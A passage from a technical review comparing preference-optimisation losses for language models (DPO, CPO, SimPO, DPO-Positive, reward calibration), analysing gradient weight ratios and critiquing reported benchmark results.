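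Li also trained the 1.5B model with 20 preference losses, running each five times. DPO scored 49.8%. Of the separate losses, Cal-DPO scored 2.4 points higher than DPO, KTO 0.7 higher and APO 1.7 lower. Of the coupled losses, IPO scored 2.6 points higher and SimPO 11.5 lower. After correction for multiple comparisons, only SimPO's difference from DPO was significant.

This is weak evidence that the other losses are equally good. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points was not significant, so the test could easily miss a difference as large as the one Gorbatovski and colleagues found in mathematics. The results do show that losses within a class can differ more than the classes do. SimPO was the worst of the preference losses in the table at the three smaller model sizes and the best at 7B.

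Li used default settings without tuning each loss, which may explain some of this. Li set β to 0.1 for both SimPO and DPO. When Gorbatovski and colleagues searched for the best β on Qwen2.5-7B, they found 0.1 for DPO but 20 for SimPO. Tuning cannot be the whole explanation, because SimPO still came first in Li's 7B comparison with β at 0.1.

### Separate losses that their developers report as better

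Lv and colleagues report that MIO, their loss on each response, matches or exceeds DPO on reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. MIO is NCA with β = 1, so this appears to contradict the results for NCA. But Gorbatovski and colleagues tried NCA on mathematics only with β between 0.0001 and 0.1, and 0.001 worked best at 7B and 0.0001 at 14B.

With these settings, NCA's target for the chosen log-ratio is 0.69 in MIO and 693 in the tuned 7B model. NCA therefore keeps the chosen response close to its original probability in MIO, while the tuned 7B model's target is so high that it hardly restrains the model. The two studies disagree about the NCA formula, but their settings differ so much that they did not test the same method.

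QRPO also beat DPO on Llama in tests by QRPO's developers, but QRPO learned from numerical rewards. The separate losses in Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparison used only the labels "chosen" and "rejected", which is probably a large disadvantage.

### Why the results disagree

A preference label records only that one response is better than another. A coupled loss trains on that comparison, whereas a separate loss treats every chosen response as a positive example, even though the chosen response to one prompt may be worse than the rejected response to another. Coupled losses therefore have an advantage when the labels come from comparisons, as in UltraFeedback.

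When users rate single responses as good or bad, the labels judge each response on its own, as a separate loss requires, and there may be no pairs for DPO. Mathematics is between this case and ordinary preference pairs, because a correct answer is correct whatever it is compared with. That may be why KTO kept up with DPO on the smaller models in Li's study. But KTO also kept up with DPO on ordinary preference pairs in its original tests, so the type of label is not the only factor.

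Label noise may favour some separate losses, but the formulas suggest that this depends on the shape of the loss, not on whether it is coupled. Suppose a rater has mislabelled a pair that the model ranks correctly, with scaled scores of −1.5 for the response labelled chosen and +1.5 for the one labelled rejected. DPO raises the pair's weight to 1.9 times its starting value, while two separate losses, APO-Zero and simplified KTO, reduce it to 0.6 times that value. But DIL-BCE, which is also separate, raises it to 1.6 times. A coupled loss such as the Savage loss can also resist outliers.

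The effect of model size is more consistent. Coupled losses improved relative to losses on each response between 3B and 8B on AlpacaEval, between 7B and 14B in mathematics, and between 3B and 7B in Li's comparison of DPO with KTO. The capacity explanation predicts that the gap should close again in models large enough for the task to be easy. Neither study included a model above 14 billion parameters, so we can't tell from their results whether the gap closes.

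Both comparisons also train on fixed data, and Gorbatovski and colleagues limit their conclusions to that setting. The result may differ when models train on fresh samples, since a non-contrastive method nearly matched DPO and SLiC in Calandriello and colleagues' online experiments.

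## Can a loss keep the contrast and protect the preferred response?

A loss can keep the contrast and protect the preferred response if it gives the preferred response a large enough update weight relative to the rejected one. Some losses add a likelihood term, and other methods penalise a fall below the reference probability or rescale the two gradients. In a 2024 experiment on mathematics, adding a likelihood term to DPO raised accuracy by 11 percentage points. For general chat, the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed, and some methods that let the preferred response become less likely score higher than methods that protect it.

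### What each repair does to the weights

DPO gives both responses the weight βσ(−βm), so the ratio of the two weights is always 1. The repairs are meant to move this ratio into the disentanglement band, the range where the rejected response becomes less likely but the chosen one does not.

| Method | Weight on the chosen response, w⁺ | Weight on the rejected response, w⁻ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
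| DPO | βσ(−βm) | βσ(−βm) | 1 |
| CPO | βσ(−βm) + λ | βσ(−βm) | Grows with the margin |
| DPO with a likelihood term | βσ(−βm) + α/L | βσ(−βm) | Grows with the margin |
| DPO-Positive | β(1 + λ)σ(−βz) if u⁺ < 0, otherwise as in DPO | βσ(−βz) if u⁺ < 0, otherwise as in DPO | 1 + λ or 1 |
| Reward calibration | Original weight × √(r*/r) | Original weight ÷ √(r*/r) | r* |

L is the number of tokens in the chosen response, u⁺ is its log-ratio, and z is the margin minus a penalty. For reward calibration, r is the original ratio and r* is a target that depends on the gradients.

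The ratio keeps growing in CPO and in DPO with a likelihood term, because the shared weight shrinks while the added weight does not. In SLiC-HF, the ratio stays fixed while the hinge is active.

### CPO

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, developed CPO for machine translation. Its loss is

−log σ(βm) − log π(y⁺|x)

where m is the margin in plain log-probabilities. Leaving out the reference model saves memory and time. The second term keeps the model close to the preferred translations. Chen, Wu and colleagues put a coefficient λ in front of it, which is 1 in the original formula.

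The training data contained three translations of each sentence: a human one, one by GPT-4 and one by ALMA-13B, the model Xu and colleagues wanted to improve. Two evaluation models scored all three. The highest-scoring translation became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. The human translation often did not score highest. For translations into English, one of the evaluation models scored ALMA's version above the human one 73% of the time.

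After training on 22,000 examples, ALMA matched or exceeded GPT-4 and the winners of a translation competition on several test sets. However, the two models that labelled the training data were also used for part of the main evaluation, so some of the improvement may reflect the kinds of translation those models tend to score highly.

CPO's likelihood term can easily outweigh the contrast. With β = 0.1 and a margin of zero, the contrastive part gives each response a weight of 0.05, and the likelihood term adds 1 to the chosen response's weight, making it 21 times the rejected one's. In the earlier example with gradient norms of 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.6, the rejected response becomes less likely only if this ratio is below 3.33. At 21, both responses would become more likely, and the rejected one would rise faster. This fits the joint rise that Chen and colleagues observed on Pythia-2.8B.

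In translation, raising the probability of both responses may do little harm, because even the rejected translations could be high quality. It is a more serious problem in safety training, where the rejected response may be something the model should never write.

### DPO with a likelihood term

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, kept DPO's reference model and divided the likelihood term by the length of the response:

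−log σ(βm) − (α/L) log π(y⁺|x)

This division makes a large difference. The table shows the weight ratio for a chosen response of 200 tokens, with β = 0.1 and α = λ = 1.

| Margin | DPO | DPO with a likelihood term | CPO as written above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 21 |
| 20 | 1 | 1.4 | 85 |
| 40 | 1 | 3.8 | 557 |
| 60 | 1 | 21 | 4,045 |

If the gradients stayed as they are in the example, the band would run from 1.2 to 3.33. The length-normalised term would be slightly too weak at first, so the log-probabilities of both responses would fall. At margins between about 11 and 38, the chosen response's log-probability would rise while the rejected one's fell, as intended. Beyond that, both would rise. At a margin of about 56, they would rise equally fast and the margin would stop growing. The likelihood term can therefore limit the margin, which DPO alone does not do, but only for pairs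 with gradients like these.

Pang and colleagues tested the loss on GSM8K with Llama-2-70B-Chat. The model wrote 30 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. If all 30 were incorrect, they could use the human solution as the chosen response. This gave about 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round. They tried four values of α and chose 1.

| Training | GSM8K accuracy |
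|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions | 65.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3% |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 73.1% |
| DPO with a likelihood term, four rounds | 81.6% |

The likelihood term added 11.3 points to DPO's accuracy on the same pairs. Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions first did not have this effect, so the term has to act while DPO is pushing the rejected solutions down. Plain DPO made the chosen solutions less likely. With the added term, they became more likely and the rejected ones less likely, as intended. Fine-tuning on only the chosen solutions made both the chosen and rejected solutions more likely.

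This is good evidence that the combination works, but it does not prove that preventing the fall caused the gain, because the extra term also trains the model directly on correct solutions. Repeated sampling contributed too. A second round raised accuracy to 78.0%, while a single round with twice as many pairs reached 74.8%.

The likelihood term remains a common recommendation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that it keeps the preferred text likely in absolute terms, and suggests that developers can also add it when training reward models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it for reasoning because the chosen response may be very different from what the model would write. That reason doesn't fit the original experiment well, since the model had written most of the chosen solutions itself.

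### DPO-Positive

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive in 2024, in a paper called *Smaug*. It adds a penalty only when the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model:

−log σ(β[m − λ max(0, −u⁺)])

If the chosen log-ratio u⁺ is zero or positive, the penalty is zero and the loss equals DPO's. If u⁺ is negative, the weight on the chosen response is 1 + λ times the weight on the rejected one.

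In the example, any λ above 0.2 reverses the fall in the chosen response's probability. Once that probability is back at its reference value, the penalty switches off and DPO lowers the probability again. With very small steps, it would therefore stay close to the reference value. The rejected response's probability would keep falling, about 9% more slowly than under DPO alone.

Real training takes larger steps, so a high λ can overshoot. With λ = 5, the ratio is 6, above the band, and the probability of the rejected response rises while the penalty is active. In Yuan and colleagues' summarisation runs, DPO-Positive consistently raised the log-probability of the chosen response, but this alone does not show that the summaries improved.

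The penalty depends on the log-probability of the whole response, so it can miss a few tokens that become very unlikely while the others become more likely. It also penalizes any fall in the chosen response's probability below its starting value, which is wrong when a better answer exists outside the pair, as in the earlier example with three responses.

### Reward calibration

A fixed coefficient cannot suit every pair, because the band depends on the gradients. Chen and colleagues therefore adjust the weights during training, using a method they call reward calibration. They aim for the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale, which is

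r* = ‖g⁻‖/‖g⁺‖

They then multiply the chosen response's weight by √(r*/r) and divide the rejected response's weight by the same number. The value of the loss doesn't change, only the gradients do. In the example r* is 2, so DPO's equal weights of 1 become 1.41 and 0.71:

| | Chosen response | Rejected response | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.20 | −2.80 | +2.60 |
| DPO with reward calibration | +0.57 | −1.13 | +1.70 |

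At this ratio, the chosen response always becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, unless their gradients point in exactly the same direction. But both changes are proportional to 1 − ρ, where ρ is the cosine between the gradients, so they are a quarter as large when ρ is 0.9 as when it is 0.6. Calibration therefore slows learning most on pairs whose gradients point in nearly the same direction.

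To save time, Chen and colleagues estimate the gradient norms from the output layer, or from the last adapter layers if they train only small added modules. On Mistral-7B, the output-layer estimate gave nearly the same band as the full gradients. They also average the estimates over many steps to reduce noise, and the length of the averaging period hardly affected results on Pythia-2.8B. Training Mistral-7B took 11.4 hours with calibration and about 11 hours without it.

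The method requires both weights to be positive, so it cannot be applied to SLiC above its threshold or to IPO beyond its target.

### Benchmark results with reward calibration

Chen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on UltraFeedback for one epoch with seven losses. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. TI-DPO is a version of DPO that weights some tokens more than others, and DIL-LSIF is closely related to DIL-BCE.

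| Loss | Class | Mistral, original | Mistral, calibrated | Qwen, original | Qwen, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Coupled | 24.26 | 36.44 | 44.80 | 45.28 |
| SimPO | Coupled | 36.36 | 36.37 | 45.52 | 45.78 |
| CPO | Coupled | 35.86 | 36.25 | 45.30 | 45.31 |
| TI-DPO | Coupled | 36.20 | 36.20 | 45.07 | 45.18 |
| DIL-BCE | Separate | 36.39 | 36.34 | 43.72 | 45.05 |
| DIL-LSIF | Separate | 36.23 | 36.38 | 45.12 | 45.35 |
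| DDRO | Separate | 16.53 | 36.34 | 45.25 | 45.20 |

Calibration appears to fix two failed runs on Mistral, one with DPO and one with the separate loss DDRO. In the other runs, the only change larger than half a point is DIL-BCE's gain on Qwen. The standard errors of the individual tests imply an uncertainty of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 points in each average, so DPO's gain of 0.48 on Qwen could easily be noise.

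The two large gains need replication because the individual Mistral scores look odd. The "Baseline" column in the next table appears to show the model's scores before preference training.

| Test | Baseline | DPO | DDRO | DPO, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 30.23 | 11.66 | 11.66 | 30.31 |
| BBH | 44.68 | 29.12 | 29.12 | 44.83 |
| ARC | 60.32 | 22.70 | 22.70 | 60.92 |
| MuSR | 41.93 | 41.53 | 35.71 | 41.67 |
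| MATH | 2.92 | 2.93 | 0.00 | 2.70 |
| GSM8K | 36.69 | 37.60 | 0.00 | 38.21 |

DPO and DDRO have identical scores, to two decimal places, on MMLU-Pro, BBH and ARC. Two differently trained models are unlikely to match this closely unless both are broken and give the same default answers. DDRO's zeros in mathematics suggest that its model was broken, but the DPO model solved as many GSM8K problems as the baseline, which a broken model could not do. A fault in the evaluation or a mix-up between saved models could explain the identical scores.

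Almost all of DPO's 12-point gain comes from those three tests. On the other three, calibration changed the average by only 0.2 points. If the first-epoch collapse was real, a second epoch of ordinary DPO reversed it, bringing the average back up to 36.84, close to the calibrated version's 36.93.

These benchmarks may also be poor at detecting the effects of preference training. The calibrated Mistral models all scored between 36.20 and 36.44, while the baseline scored 36.13. Chen and colleagues used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ and trained only small added modules, so most of these models may have changed very little.

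### Evidence that protection improves the model

The Pythia-2.8B results are better evidence, because Chen and colleagues trained that model with a much higher learning rate and its likelihoods clearly moved. Calibration raised the average over four benchmarks by 1.9 points for DPO and by 2.3 for both IPO and SimPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the calibrated DPO model had a length-adjusted win rate of 70.6%, apparently against the uncalibrated one. The win rate was only 51.4% for DIL-BCE, which already preserved the chosen response's likelihood. Calibration thus helped most where that likelihood had been falling, as the theory predicts.

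An alternative explanation is that calibration simply slowed training. In the worked example, it reduces the growth of the margin by a third. For each model, all the losses used the same learning rate, which may have been too high for DPO on Pythia. Running ordinary DPO with a lower learning rate would help separate the two explanations.

Geng and colleagues found that when both responses in a pair were very strong, chosen-only training helped and DPO did harm. This also suggests that protecting the preferred response is useful, but they did not test a loss that combined chosen-only training with DPO.

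### Evidence that it improves only the training curve

Other Pythia results don't fit the theory. Without calibration, DDRO (29.6) and CPO (29.2) had the highest average scores, although DDRO failed to preserve the chosen response and CPO made both responses more likely. DIL-BCE had the intended likelihood curves but scored 28.3. Calibrating DDRO lowered its score to 28.3. On Qwen, DIL-BCE gained more from calibration than any other loss, even though its likelihoods were already fairly stable.

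Comparisons on chat also give little support to likelihood terms. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, list length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for models trained on UltraFeedback:

| Method | Mistral 7B, Base | Mistral 7B, Instruct | Llama 3 8B, Base | Llama 3 8B, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
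| CPO | 9.8% | 23.8% | 10.8% | 28.9% |
| SLiC | 10.9% | 24.1% | 12.3% | 26.9% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |
| RMiPO | 22.3% | 38.1% | 25.2% | 49.1% |

CPO's length-adjusted score was lower than DPO's in every setting, though its unadjusted score was higher on Mistral Instruct, at 28.8% to 24.9%. Unlike DPO, CPO has no reference model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its likelihood term. But SimPO has no reference model either, and it beat DPO in every setting, although it can make both responses less likely. Many of the older methods' scores appear to match results published with SimPO in 2024, so they may not be independent evidence from 2026.

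Liao and colleagues' RMiPO builds on SimPO and sets a larger target margin when the two responses differ little in how closely they relate to the prompt. AMaPO, from Deng and colleagues, sets a larger target for pairs the model ranks wrongly and none for pairs it already ranks correctly. If training treats these targets as constants, both methods change how strongly each pair is weighted but leave the weight ratio between the two responses at SimPO's value, the rejected response's length divided by the chosen one's. Their reported gains over DPO and SimPO would then come without rebalancing the two responses.

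*AIPO* (2024) reports a similar result in iterative training, where performance improved even though the chosen and rejected responses both became less likely. The researchers still added a length-normalised likelihood term because they were concerned that rapid changes in the model's output might be unstable.

A fine-tuning term can also do harm. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparison, it harmed ORPO and ASFT when they followed a separate fine-tuning stage. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, the chosen response's likelihood stayed stable with such a term, but the model still lost ability.

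The results on mathematics seem to conflict, since adding a likelihood term helped Pang and colleagues but made no difference in the 2025 experiments with online and semi-online DPO. This may be because Pang and colleagues trained for up to 5,000 steps on one set of pairs, while the 2025 runs used more recently generated responses. In the 2025 runs, the likelihood of the chosen responses fell little even without the term, so the term had little to correct.
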